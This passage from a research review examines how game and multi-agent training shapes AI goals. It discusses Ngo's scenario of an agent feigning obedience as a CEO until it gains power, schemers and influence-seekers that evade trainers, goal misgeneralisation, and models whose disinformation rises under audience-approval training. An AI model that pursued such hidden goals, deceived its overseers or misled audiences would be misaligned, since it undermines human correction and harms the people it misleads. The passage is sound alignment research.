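| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 43.1 | 53.7 | 47.9 | 48.8 |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3 | 61.8 | 65.1 | 65.4 |

For Qwen3-4B-Base, imitation contributed 17.0 points of the 19.4-point gain, or 88%, and self-play contributed the other 2.4. Across the four models, self-play accounted for between 3% and 16% of the total gain. Its contribution depended on a new way of estimating the average result $b$. This method pools information from similar games because the model plays each variant only a few times. With Liu and colleagues' running averages instead, self-play raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score by 0.2 points, from 62.5 to 62.7, and slightly lowered the scores of Mistral-Nemo-Instruct and GLM-4-9B.

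The order of the stages affects how much of the improvement is attributed to each. Self-play came second, after imitation had already produced the easier gains. In *SPIRAL*, self-play started directly from the base model and produced larger gains than imitation did. Both stages may bring out much the same abilities, in which case whichever comes first produces most of the gains.

Imitation is also only indirect evidence for Ngo's prediction, because the student copies text and earns no reward, and its teacher had learned to reason before it played these games. When Li and colleagues removed the reasoning and kept only the moves, the average for Qwen3-4B-Base fell from 45.5 to 28.8, so the useful part was the teacher's reasoning. For this model, imitating that reasoning on other problems worked almost as well as imitating it on games, scoring 1.7 points lower. For Mistral-Nemo-Instruct, the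 non-game problems were better by 5.8 points, and imitating only the three games from *SPIRAL* left the model slightly worse than before, at 42.7.

On maths alone, however, Qwen3-4B-Base scored higher after imitating games (45.7) than after imitating the non-game problems (40.6), even though 43% of those problems were competition maths. Li and colleagues suggest that the new betting and trading games helped because they require arithmetic, such as adding up the values of a hand. More kinds of game also helped when the amount of text stayed the same, and the average score rose from 59.1 with four families to 63.5 with 23. More text from the same 29 families made almost no difference beyond about 1,000 game records.

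In *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026) trained separate networks to play board games by self-play. Before each recorded move, a network searched through 50 simulated continuations. A program turned the results into text that compared the best move with an alternative and described the opponent's possible reply. After Qwen3-4B-Base was trained to imitate these texts, its average score on six maths tests rose from 24.1 to 36.6. The proxy reward trained the game-playing networks, and the language model learned from their search results. Those networks couldn't have passed on any knowledge of maths, so it must have come from pretraining, but practice in comparing moves and their consequences apparently helped the model use it.

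### Gains from random rewards

If game training mainly makes existing abilities more usable, the game itself might hardly matter. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al., 2025) tested an extreme version of this possibility in maths training by rewarding answers at random. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, reports that random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for rewarding correct answers. Models from the Llama and OLMo2 families gained little or got worse, and the gains largely vanished on the 2025 AIME.

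In the simplest training method, random rewards shouldn't do this. If the reward $R$ has nothing to do with the response, the average update is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R-b)\,\nabla\log\pi\big]=\mathbb{E}[R-b]\;\mathbb{E}[\nabla\log\pi]=0$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability the model gives its response, and $\nabla\log\pi$ is the change to the network that would make this response more likely. The average of $\nabla\log\pi$ is zero because the probabilities of all responses must add up to 1, so one can't rise unless another falls. Random rewards therefore change the model, but in no particular direction.

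Practical methods, however, usually use clipping, which limits how far one update can change a token's probability. The updates then no longer have to cancel exactly. One explanation for Shao and colleagues' result is that clipping strengthens habits the model already has, such as setting out solutions like computer code. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that clipped updates with random rewards mainly change how varied the model's responses are. *Checking the Checkers* also reports evidence against clipping as the main cause, because the bias from clipping seems too small and gains appear in some stronger models outside the Qwen family.

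Another explanation is that the model had seen the test. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH500 problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the random-reward experiment with a similar result. It adds that the Qwen model's starting score was probably too low because the test used an unfamiliar prompt format, so some of the improvement would come from getting used to the format. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) examines how much of the gain on unrelated tasks comes from adapting to the format. According to *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), random rewards can also make a real ability more usable if the model can already produce the relevant behaviour from the prompt.

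All of this could apply to the game studies, since Liu and colleagues used clipping and most of their large gains came from Qwen models. They cite the runs against random opponents as evidence that random rewards aren't enough, but playing a random opponent differs from receiving a random reward. A model that plays well against a random opponent wins more often, and once it wins nearly always, its reward is almost constant.

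The runs against Mistral and Gemini are a better control because they used the same games and the same kind of prompts as self-play, so practice with the format can't easily explain why self-play did better. The 8-point gain of Octothinker-8B-Base is also useful evidence, because this model descends from Llama, a family that gained little from random rewards. Qwen3-4B-Base improved on the 2025 AIME too, from 6.2% to 13.3%, but Qwen3 came out about two months after the competition and may have been trained on the problems.

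For imitation, Li and colleagues answer much of the objection with their controls. The non-game problems had the same teacher, answer format and amount of text as the games, so the games' 1.7-point advantage for Qwen3-4B-Base must come from something else about the games. It is less clear how much of the rest of the 17-point gain was due to format, because the control without reasoning taught the model the format but also taught it to answer without thinking, which hides any benefit from the format.

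A direct test of whether self-play's gains depend on the reward would keep the games and prompts but assign wins and losses at random. None of the main comparisons in *SPIRAL*, *MARSHAL* or *GAMESMITH* does this. Self-play and fixed opponents produced different results, so it is unlikely that any reward would have worked equally well, but this doesn't show how much of the gain on maths tests required a meaningful reward.

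Training without an opponent can also improve performance on other kinds of tasks. Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2.5 by reinforcement learning on tasks with images, such as counting objects and reading charts. Its scores on text-only tests also rose, from 84.7% to 86.4% on MMLU-Pro and from 84.3% to 86.4% on GPQA-Diamond. These gains are about as large as those from adding self-play to imitation in Li and colleagues' experiments.

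### A temporary reward for delegation

Kimi K2.5 is also an example of teamwork training at an AI company. For large tasks, one copy of the model acts as an orchestrator, which divides up the work and creates other agents, called subagents, to do the parts at the same time. In its launch announcement, Kimi gives a maximum of 100 subagents. Only the orchestrator learns during this training. Its reward for an answer $y$ to a task $x$ is

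$$r_{\mathrm{PARL}}(x,y)=\lambda_1\,r_{\mathrm{parallel}}+\lambda_2\,r_{\mathrm{finish}}+r_{\mathrm{perf}}(x,y)$$

The last term, $r_{\mathrm{perf}}$, measures the success and quality of the answer. The other two are auxiliary rewards for working as a team. The first, $r_{\mathrm{parallel}}$, rewards the orchestrator for creating subagents, because an orchestrator that has not yet learned to use them tends to do everything itself. With this reward alone, the orchestrator could score well by creating dozens of subagents with nothing useful to do, so $r_{\mathrm{finish}}$ rewards subtasks that the subagents complete. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ fall to zero during training, much like the sumo wrestlers' helper reward, leaving only $r_{\mathrm{perf}}$.

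The tasks also make delegation worthwhile in itself. Many require the model to search a large number of independent sources, and the limit on its work depends on how long the slowest subagent takes:

$$\text{CriticalSteps}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(S_{\mathrm{main}}^{(t)}+\max_i S_{\mathrm{sub},i}^{(t)}\Big)$$

Here $S_{\mathrm{main}}^{(t)}$ is the number of steps the orchestrator takes in stage $t$, and $S_{\mathrm{sub},i}^{(t)}$ is the number that subagent $i$ takes. Suppose a job needs 42 steps of searching. If the orchestrator spends one step dividing it among three subagents, which then take 10, 12 and 20 steps, the total is 1 + 20 = 21. If each takes 14, the total is 1 + 14 = 15. A fourth subagent that repeats another subagent's work doesn't reduce the total further. The orchestrator therefore has an incentive to divide work well even when it is no longer rewarded for creating subagents, and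 Moonshot AI reports that the amount of parallel work kept growing during training.

On tasks that required wide searches, the team was up to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent. A combined measure of the completeness and accuracy of its findings rose from 72.8% to 79.0%. This comparison shows that the trained team is useful, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the two temporary rewards, because the team also had more agents to do the work.

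The reward for creating subagents is a proxy reward, like virtual food, since nobody needs subagents for their own sake. But it has a much smaller role than Ngo imagined. It gets one useful behaviour started, then gives way to a reward for work that users may want. Moonshot AI also freezes the subagents, so they can't provide an autocurriculum. It freezes them partly because a correct final answer doesn't show which subagents did good work. The same difficulty led OpenAI to start its Dota team with mostly individual rewards. The orchestrator learns to manage subagents that never adapt to it and can't learn to bargain with it, deceive it or form coalitions against it.

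## Which goals this training should produce, in theory

The experiments so far didn't show what the agents would pursue outside the game. In *Multi-agent safety*, Ngo argued that a food-world agent that has learned to plan and bargain may use those skills to pursue something other than food.

### How a useful habit could become a lasting motive

A gatherer's harvest depends on whether other agents steal, share or fight, so training favours whatever helps it cope with them. Some of what it learns is useful only in particular places, such as where one kind of berry grows. But Ngo expects gathering resources, such as food, and building coalitions to help in almost any situation, so training would reinforce them repeatedly. The agent may eventually want resources and allies for their own sake. Ngo calls such a deeply ingrained goal a core motivation.

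When the agent moves on to real work, Ngo expects it to need only a little fine-tuning because it already has general skills, much as people need only a few years of learning to do jobs that didn't exist when humans evolved. But he thinks so little training is unlikely to reliably change a motive that formed over a much longer time. In a comment on the post, he compares fine-tuning to switching to a new task 99% of the way through training, and adds that 99% is probably too low. For humans, 10,000 years of civilisation are only about 0.005% of the roughly 200 million years since the first mammals.

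Ngo gives the example of an agent that wants to amass resources. A company fine-tunes it to be its CEO but doesn't want it to hoard resources for itself. The agent could lose its old motive, or it could keep the motive and realise that it will get more in the long run by feigning obedience until it has more power. It would look like a good CEO in both cases. Ngo considers feigned obedience more likely because it takes only "one additional inference", while losing the motive means removing a goal that training has reinforced many times.

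### Is pretence only one inference away?

This count is fair only if the agent already has everything else that pretending requires. The agent has to care about resources it could get much later, perhaps years after training. It also has to know that its trainers would change it if they saw it hoard, and expect a better opportunity once they stop watching. An agent with general intelligence and long experience of rivals might know all this. The hide-and-seek agents only played short games, so they had no reason to learn any of it.

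Fine-tuning makes many small changes to the network that raise the reward. Removing the goal and adding an inference raise it equally because both stop the hoarding, so the result depends on which changes are easiest to reach from the network's current state. The agent might also learn to leave the company's money alone at work but keep hoarding everywhere else, with no plan to deceive anybody, which is an outcome Ngo doesn't consider. That requires no inference about its trainers, and it leaves the old motive in place.

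Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* gives a reason to think pretence might not last. A pretending agent needs some reasoning that would make it stop obeying once obedience no longer serves its long-term goal. During training, obedience always serves that goal, so this reasoning never affects what the agent does. It may gradually disappear with further training, leaving an agent whose goal is simply to do well in training.

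This is a good objection if fine-tuning lasts a long time. Longer fine-tuning is more likely to remove both a hoarding motive and the reasoning behind the pretence, but fine-tuning that is too short to remove the motive may also be too short to remove the reasoning.

It is also uncertain how hard an old motive is to remove. If many later skills depend on it, training can't easily change it without harming them. But the network may have come to store it in a simple, separate form that a small change could disable. The CEO example therefore describes a possible outcome for a capable agent, but counting inferences doesn't show that it is the most likely one.

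### Resources as a means and as an end

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) makes a better-known argument that advanced AI will want resources. It starts with an agent that already has a final goal, meaning something it wants for its own sake. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that some things would help agents with a wide range of final goals, in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. For example, an agent that wants to calculate digits of pi has a reason to keep existing so that it can calculate more of them. It also has a reason to stop anyone from changing its goal, because it would calculate fewer if it wanted something else.

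Ngo notes in a footnote that his argument is about how training gives an agent its goals. His argument and Bostrom's predict different behaviour when resources are useless. Suppose an agent has to solve a puzzle and could also take a pile of gold that doesn't help solve it. Bostrom's agent has no reason to take the gold unless it expects to need it later. Ngo's agent might take it anyway, because it has come to want possessions for their own sake. In 2022, Ngo told the podcast host Daniel Filan, in *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, that an AI might seek power to achieve some other goal or just for the sake of it, as some people do.

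The example of the deceptive CEO depends on both arguments. The CEO wants resources because of its training, and it pretends because its trainers would otherwise change what it wants. Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?* supports the reasoning behind the pretence. It uses decision theory to study agents with randomly chosen desires, and finds that rational choice is biased towards preserving those desires and leaving less to chance. But this result is about rational agents, and doesn't show that a trained network will reason like one.

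The reward itself can also turn means into ends. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy note that reward functions often mix what people ultimately want with what they believe will help them get it. Singh and colleagues' best reward for the world with food and water is a deliberate example, because it penalised thirst although the designer cared only about hunger. The designer values everything a proxy reward measures only as a means. If the agent learned to want exactly what the reward measures, it would still want virtual berries when the company used it as a CEO.

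### Why the reward leaves the goal open

A reward can't distinguish between two agents that behave identically, like the two that sought water for different reasons. It may also barely distinguish between agents whose behaviour differs only occasionally. Suppose a gatherer meets 100 kinds of situation equally often and earns a point whenever it picks the berries. In 95 of them, there is nothing else to take, so an agent that wants food and an agent that wants to own as much as possible both pick the berries. Only the other five can separate the two motives, because there the agent has to choose between a few berries and a large heap of stones, which earns nothing.

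The difference is easy to miss in a small amount of data. If the training method looks at 20 random situations at a time, $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%, of these batches contain none of the five. Over a long training period, however, the agent that wants food earns 100 points for every 95 that the hoarder earns, so training should gradually correct the hoarder. It can do this in several ways:

| What the agent wants | Points in the 95 situations | Points in the other five | Total |
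|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| As many possessions as possible | 95 | 0 | 95 |
| Possessions, but it habitually leaves stones when there are berries | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Possessions, but it acts as if it wanted food until training ends | 95 | 5 | 100 |

The reward rules out only the simple hoarder. The other three agents get the same score and could still behave very differently in a world with gold. Adding gold to training wouldn't expose the pretending agent, which passes every test it recognises as part of training.

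Something other than the reward must determine which of the three motives the agent learns, such as which is easiest for the network to learn or which it learned first. If the agent came to want possessions before it saw a heap of stones, learning to leave the stones may be a smaller change than learning to want food. Ngo's argument is most plausible in cases like this, where the old motive almost always leads to the right action and training has to correct only a few exceptions.

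*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) gives an even simpler case. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object in its world, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects as for reaching the goal.

### The evidence from human evolution

Evolution is the main real example of a simple standard of success producing general intelligence. Natural selection favoured genes that spread, and it produced humans, who are capable of abstract thought, long-term memory and understanding other minds. Humans want food, status, friendship and many other things, but most don't try to have as many descendants as possible, and many use contraception.

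Turner concludes from this only that selecting agents for something doesn't guarantee that they will pursue it, and one counterexample is enough to establish that. Ngo also draws on evolution, citing people's fairly robust basic biological drives as evidence that old motives last. Such drives can have new effects in a new environment. In *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, Mallen gives the example of people with a high tolerance for risk, who are more likely to become entrepreneurs, extreme athletes or criminals.

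But the human evidence for persistence is mixed. Mallen also attributes a great deal of human motivation to cultural evolution rather than to selection in the ancestral environment. For instance, some monks give up property and family, although wanting both must have long helped their ancestors. A learned way of life can evidently override old motives in some people, even if they still feel them.

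Shulman and Bostrom's *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* raises a separate objection to treating human evolution as evidence that such training will produce general intelligence. Observers will always find that intelligent life arose on their planet, even if evolution produces it on only one planet in a trillion. Our existence is therefore weak evidence of how often a similar process would succeed.

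One reply is that octopuses, crows and elephants are also fairly intelligent, although their common ancestor with us resembled a flatworm. In a set of slides, Shulman lists three possible explanations. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily, or the step from crow or chimpanzee to human may be very hard. The flatworm-like ancestor may also have had an unusually extensible kind of brain, which would have been a lucky accident. The other animals therefore strengthen the evolutionary argument but do not settle it.

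This objection applies more to the skill claim than to the goal claim. Observers have to be intelligent, but they don't have to want things other than descendants. So the gap between what evolution selected for and what people want is still evidence about goals, although evolution differs from machine learning in important ways.

### How training differs from evolution

Evolution changes genes, which build a brain that then learns for decades. Gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, directly adjusts the network that acts. *Two notions of a goal* argues that very few of the states humans aim for are innate and that people learn the rest from feedback. The reward in training might therefore be more like the feedback a person gets in life than like selection in evolution. Ngo told Filan that gradient descent is a bit like both evolution and learning in the brain.

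How much we should expect old motives to persist depends on the analogy we use. If training resembles evolution, the old motives had the equivalent of millions of years to form, and fine-tuning lasts the equivalent of only a few. If training resembles learning in a brain, the earlier training is more like childhood and fine-tuning is more like a first job. People keep many motives from childhood but also lose many.

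Another difference is that evolution could hardly have given our ancestors the goal of spreading their genes, because they had no concept of a gene. Ngo similarly writes that genetic fitness was too abstract for our motivational systems to acquire easily. But *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that an AI trained on a large amount of human text learns concepts like honesty and helpfulness very early, which makes them more likely to shape its motives. The essay grants that a model can understand a concept without caring about it.

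If Ngo's argument is right, pretraining on text should also affect which motives an agent develops. In the food world, agents compete during the long early phase, so competition forms their core motivations. In *SPIRAL*, self-play was only a brief addition to pretraining. If the longest and earliest phase produces the deepest motives, a language model's deepest motives should come mostly from text, and a few hundred steps of poker should produce only shallow ones. In 2020, Ngo thought the language model GPT-3 came closest to his picture of long training followed by brief fine-tuning, but he wasn't sure it was useful to speak of its motivations. His worry about competition becomes more serious for language models if reinforcement learning makes up a large part of their training.

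### Would the agent want the reward itself?

Turner thinks that training probably won't produce agents that mainly want reward, at least with the common methods that directly adjust a policy. He defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably prefers reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. The argument for the opposite view is that reward is the one thing that goes with success in every training situation, so one might expect an agent to want it above all.

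In his view, reward strengthens whatever processing led to it. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts trash in a bin. The robot's network is processing information about trash and bins when the reward arrives, so the reward strengthens its tendency to recognise trash and pick it up. Later the robot may learn that the button causes these changes. It still has no reason to press the button itself, because its decisions have been about trash and pressing the button doesn't clear any away. It even has a reason not to, since pressing the button might turn it into a robot that cares about buttons.

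Some theorems guarantee that an agent will eventually find the policy with the highest reward, which could include pressing the button, but only if the agent explores very thoroughly. Turner argues that a real robot that tried every action at least once would quickly destroy itself. If the robot never presses the button, training can't reinforce pressing it.

The opposing argument is that an agent that understands its situation and aims for reward will score higher than one that aims to do the task whenever the two goals call for different actions. If the person sometimes rewards the robot for hiding trash under a carpet, a robot that wants reward will hide it, and training will favour that robot. This argument is weaker when the reward is an accurate count of berries or wins, because wanting berries or wins then leads to the same score as wanting reward, as in the table with the stones.

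Turner concedes that when an agent trains on many different tasks, each task strengthens its own habits, but all of them may strengthen thinking about reward. Training on XLand's many games should therefore be more likely to produce an interest in reward than training on hide-and-seek alone. Turner also concedes that he hadn't analysed what happens when reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained language model. Such a model may already know what reward is and think about it from the start, which would remove one obstacle to wanting it.

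Turner expects capable agents to care about reward, but as a secondary motive. In a footnote, he guesses that most people, unless they were very hungry, would prefer the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza to the pizza without the pleasure. This preference could count against his view, but he says he doesn't know how pleasure relates to the brain's reward signal, so the example doesn't show that people want reward in his sense.

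For the food world, Turner's account suggests an agent that cares about whatever its decisions involved when it was rewarded, including food, rivals, stores and allies, so the account is compatible with Ngo's prediction. But it doesn't imply that a desire for resources will grow into one goal that governs everything the agent does. The agent might have many separate tendencies, each active in situations like those that formed it.

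A tendency like this may not involve any planning. An agent that grabs berries by reflex will grab them in front of its trainers too, and fine-tuning can correct the habit. Only an agent that uses the motive to make plans could hide it. So in Ngo's CEO, the attachment to resources has to be strong and also has to become a goal for the part of the network that plans.

### Motives that score equally well

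The behavioural selection model, which Mallen and Shlegeris proposed in 2025, predicts which cognitive patterns training selects. Cognitive patterns are parts of an AI's processing that can drive its behaviour. According to the model, a pattern is more likely to be present in the final AI if it leads to actions in training that help that same pattern survive and influence the AI's behaviour after release.

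Mallen describes three kinds of motivation that would do very well under this selection. A fitness-seeker wants to be selected, or wants something close to that, such as reward. A schemer wants something else in the long term, such as power, and does well in training in order to get it. A kludge is a collection of narrower motives that happen to produce the behaviour that training selects for. In the food world, a fitness-seeker would gather berries to get a high score, and a schemer would gather them so that its trainers release it unchanged. A kludge might have separate urges to pick berries, rob weak neighbours and join strong ones.

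If each is as good as it can be, all three get the same score, so something else must determine which one emerges. Redwood Research suggests that simple goals may have an advantage, because a single goal that applies everywhere gets reinforced in more circumstances. Ngo gives a similar argument for why training would favor goals involving resources and coalitions. But wanting reward applies even more widely than wanting resources, since every success is rewarded. A fitness-seeker also doesn't need to think about what happens after training, as a schemer does. By this reasoning, training could produce Ngo's deceptive CEO, but an agent that wants a high score is at least as plausible.

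Different kinds of fitness-seeker pose different dangers. An agent that cares only about its reward in the current episode has no reason to pretend for years, because the episode will end long before then. It might still seize power if it thought its whole time as CEO was one episode. An influence-seeker wants to keep affecting what the AI does, and would give up reward now if that helped it avoid being replaced, so it is much more like Ngo's CEO. Redwood Research warns that developers who remove the fitness-seekers they notice might select for influence-seekers, which are harder to notice.

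The model works best if training comes close to finding the highest-scoring behaviour, but Ngo doubts that such behaviour is a good guide to motives. He told Filan that dog breeding gives dogs an incentive, in some abstract sense, to take over the world, but in practice it doesn't push their motives in that direction. Dogs are a weak test because no dog could do that. Still, the example shows that selection need not find the best imaginable strategy for getting selected.

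Mallen acknowledges that the model leaves out how an AI might change its own motives by reflecting on them, which he thinks could be the main influence. The model also leaves out cultural change. This could be a serious gap for the food world, where the hope is that agents will communicate and learn from each other. For instance, a group could develop a custom of sharing and pass it on to new members.

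### Four possible goals

These accounts suggest four main possibilities for an agent from the food world. They may be hard to tell apart in training, but the agent might run a company very differently depending on which one is true:

| What the agent pursues | What it might do as CEO | Which account suggests it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Whatever raises its score, including changing the score if it can | The behavioural selection model, as a fitness-seeker |
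| Winning | Try to beat other firms even when working with them would earn more | Turner's, if its rewarded decisions were mostly about rivals |
| Resources and allies | Hoard money and build a following, perhaps only after people trust it | Ngo's, and the behavioural selection model as a schemer |
| Habits tied to particular situations | Work normally until something resembles a contest over food | Turner's, and the behavioural selection model as a kludge |

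A real agent could have a mixture of these. For example, it might want to win whenever it has a clear rival and otherwise follow habits. The mixture should depend on how it trained. A small network that starts from nothing and plays one game has little opportunity to form a concept of reward, so it seems most likely to learn habits. A pretrained language model that practises thousands of different games already has the concept and encounters it in every game.

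Gaining resources and allies is most likely to become a goal under the conditions Ngo described, in which capable agents compete for a very long time in a world where storing goods and making friends nearly always helps them. In his conversation with Filan, Ngo was optimistic about AI in general partly because it might surpass us at research before it surpasses us at seeking power. Humans evolved to gather resources, hunt and fight, and are much less specialised for mathematics or alignment research, but an AI could have a different background. Training in a food world would weaken this hope, because the agents would practise gathering, hunting and fighting first.

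## Experiments on the goals that trained agents acquire

Several goals can earn the same score in training, like the three motives that all led a gatherer to pick berries and leave the stones. To find out which goal an agent has learned, researchers change its environment after training so that the goals lead to different actions, then watch what the agent does. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) did this with simple video games.

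In CoinRun, the agent starts on the left of an obstacle course and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. For the test, Langosco and colleagues put it in random places. The agent still avoided enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the one its reward was meant to teach. The reward was accurate, since only the coin earned points.

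Langosco and colleagues let the agent walk through the wall to test whether it had learned to go right or to go to the wall. It kept going right in all 114 cases. But the agent also had a second network, which estimated future reward during training. This network's estimates were highest just before the wall and did not clearly depend on whether a coin was visible. The two parts of the agent had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin.

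Placing the coin randomly in only 2% of the training levels largely fixed the problem, and the agent went for the coin much more often in the test. A food world as rich as the one Ngo imagined might prevent many errors of this kind. But it wouldn't help with anything that stays the same throughout training, and Ngo worries that resources and allies would be useful nearly everywhere.

### Surplus keys and useless shields

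In CoinRun, the end of the level was only where the coin happened to be. In Keys and Chests, another of Langosco and colleagues' games, the agent came to pursue keys, which it needed to earn reward. It was rewarded only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so the agent could use every key. The test levels had twice as many keys as chests. There, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which showed how many it already had.

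This experiment is the closest small-scale test of Ngo's idea that a useful means can become a goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a version of the same game and similarly describes keys as having instrumental but no intrinsic value. Its levels with 3 keys and 10 chests hardly distinguish an agent that wants chests from one that also wants keys, because both should pick up all three keys. With 10 keys and 3 chests, seven keys are useless, so the two agents should behave differently.

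Collecting useless keys also reduces the agent's reward, because it delays the chests. Suppose each of the seven extra keys takes five steps to fetch, and the agent fetches them all before it opens any chest. With a discount factor of 0.99, a chest opened 35 steps later is worth only $0.99^{35}$, or about 70%, of its undelayed value. Frequent training on such levels would discourage the habit, but Langosco and colleagues' agent had never seen a level with too many keys.

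The game leaves out much of what Ngo described. The agent has no rivals, and its network has no memory, so it may have learned little more than to walk towards keys. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to pursue keys more easily because it came across them more often than it could open chests. The experiment shows how a means can turn into something like an end. Ngo's argument also requires the new goal to survive fine-tuning, but Langosco and colleagues didn't test this by training the agent further on levels with surplus keys.

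Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found a similar effect with shields that protect an agent from monsters. The agent earns 1 point for each apple and loses 1 when a monster catches it. It can pick up shields, and a monster that runs into an agent with a shield is destroyed along with the shield. They trained one agent in 25-step games, in which monsters were almost always around. In a 200-step test, this agent often destroyed all the monsters early on but kept collecting shields, and got fewer apples than an agent trained on long games.

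Apples earned reward in training and shields never did, so the agent had enough information to tell them apart. It did collect somewhat fewer shields once the monsters were gone. Agents trained in 100-step games had experienced a world without monsters, and they behaved almost exactly like agents trained in 200-step games. A goal acquired under pressure from opponents can therefore persist after the opponents are gone, but fairly ordinary variety in training was enough to prevent this here.

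### An agent that follows its partner

In Shah and colleagues' most relevant example for Ngo's claim, the learner had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed from game to game, gaining reward for each correct visit and losing some for each wrong one. In training, an expert partner sometimes visited the spheres in the right order, and the learner found that it could follow the partner instead of trying out different orders. It also learned to remember the order, because the partner could disappear during the game.

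For the test, Shah and colleagues replaced the expert with a partner that always visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed this partner too, kept losing points, and did far worse than an agent that moved at random. Its network received past rewards as an input, so the agent could in principle have detected the losses and started to explore.

The behaviour came from interaction, as Ngo would expect. The agent received rewards only for its own visits to the spheres, but whenever it had a partner, following that partner had led to rewards. Its designers may have contributed by accident, because they also trained the network to predict the partner's position. This could have made the partner unusually prominent in what the agent learned.

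Nobody was adjusting the agent's network during the test either, so its losses could influence it only through what it observed. In another experiment, Shah and colleagues let an agent learn without interruption. It earned reward by chopping trees, which grew back more slowly when few were left. While the agent was clumsy, chopping faster was always better. Once it became skilled, it cut down nearly every tree and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. When the researchers set the slowest regrowth rate to zero, the agent destroyed all the trees and had no chance to recover.

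Shah and colleagues point out that they built many of their examples to produce goal misgeneralisation, so the examples are weak evidence of how often it happens. The example with the partner came instead from an existing project on how agents learn from each other, which makes it better evidence that interaction can lead to misgeneralised goals without anyone trying to produce them.

### When behaviour counts as a goal

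An agent that walks into a corner might be looking for something there, or it might just be stuck. Langosco and colleagues propose a way to tell the difference. They compare two explanations of the path $\tau$ that the agent took:

$$p_{\mathrm{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_{R}p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R),\qquad p_{\mathrm{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_{d}p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

The first probability, $p_{\mathrm{agt}}$, is how likely the path would be if the agent were pursuing some reward function $R$. It is an average over the possible reward functions, weighted by how plausible each one was beforehand, $\eta(R)$. The second is a similar average over fixed rules $d$ that involve no goal, such as "always turn left". If $p_{\mathrm{agt}}$ is larger and the agent earns little reward in the new situation, Langosco and colleagues count this as goal misgeneralisation.

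One experiment compared a goal explanation of an agent's behavior with a fixed-rule explanation in a small grid world where any free square could be the goal. In one case, the agent walked to the square where the goal had been in training. This path was about 8 million times as likely under the goal explanation as under the fixed-rule explanation. When an agent got stuck after starting from a new place, the fixed-rule explanation fit its behavior better.

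The method works only if researchers can list the possible goals, and the calculation quickly becomes impractical as worlds get larger. Langosco and colleagues add that the method does not naturally suit systems with several agents, which is a serious drawback for studying anything like Ngo's food world.

Even a clear result shows only how the agent behaved in the test. Shah and colleagues' definition doesn't require the agent to represent a goal or desire it. The agent might collect surplus keys out of simple habit, whereas Ngo's deceptive CEO must have a goal it can plan for. To test for such a goal, researchers would have to see whether an agent finds new ways to get keys in several unfamiliar worlds, and whether it keeps seeking them after training starts to reward something else.

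### Models trained to win over an audience

Language models are harder to test in this way because they learn about concepts such as honesty and rivalry from text before reinforcement learning begins. Researchers therefore measure the same behaviour before and after training. El and Zou (2025) did this in *Moloch's Bargain* for models that compete for customers, voters and readers.

The language models Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote sales pitches from real product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. A model wrote two versions of each text, and another language model, GPT-4o-mini, played an audience of 20 people with different biographies, who each chose the version they preferred. In one training method, the model learned to imitate the version most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning behind it.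 In a second method, called text feedback, it also learned to predict what the audience members thought of the two versions.

El and Zou then let the trained models compete against the untrained ones on new items and had GPT-4o check the messages for harmful content. These are some of the results, with each model's success next to its own change in behaviour:

| Task | Model and method | Win rate against untrained model | Harmful behaviour | Before | After |
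|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama, imitation | 56.3% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Sales | Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Sales | Qwen, imitation | 50.1% | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Elections | Llama, text feedback | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen, text feedback | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
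| Social media | Llama, text feedback | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

The abstract links a 6.3% increase in sales to a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing that came from a different training method. Llama trained by imitation won 56.3% of its comparisons, 6.3 percentage points above half, and its misrepresentation rose by 5.7%. The 14.0% rise came from training with text feedback and amounts to about three more misleading pitches among 1,024 products. The abstract's election figures combine results from both models. Its social media figures come from the same model and training method, and they show that disinformation almost tripled.

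Harmful behaviour increased in most cases, even though El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. But Llama's disinformation on social media fell by more than a quarter while the model became more successful. The results also depended on the audience. When El and Zou replaced the biographies with details such as age, education and income, misrepresentation and populist language still increased on average, but election disinformation did not, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

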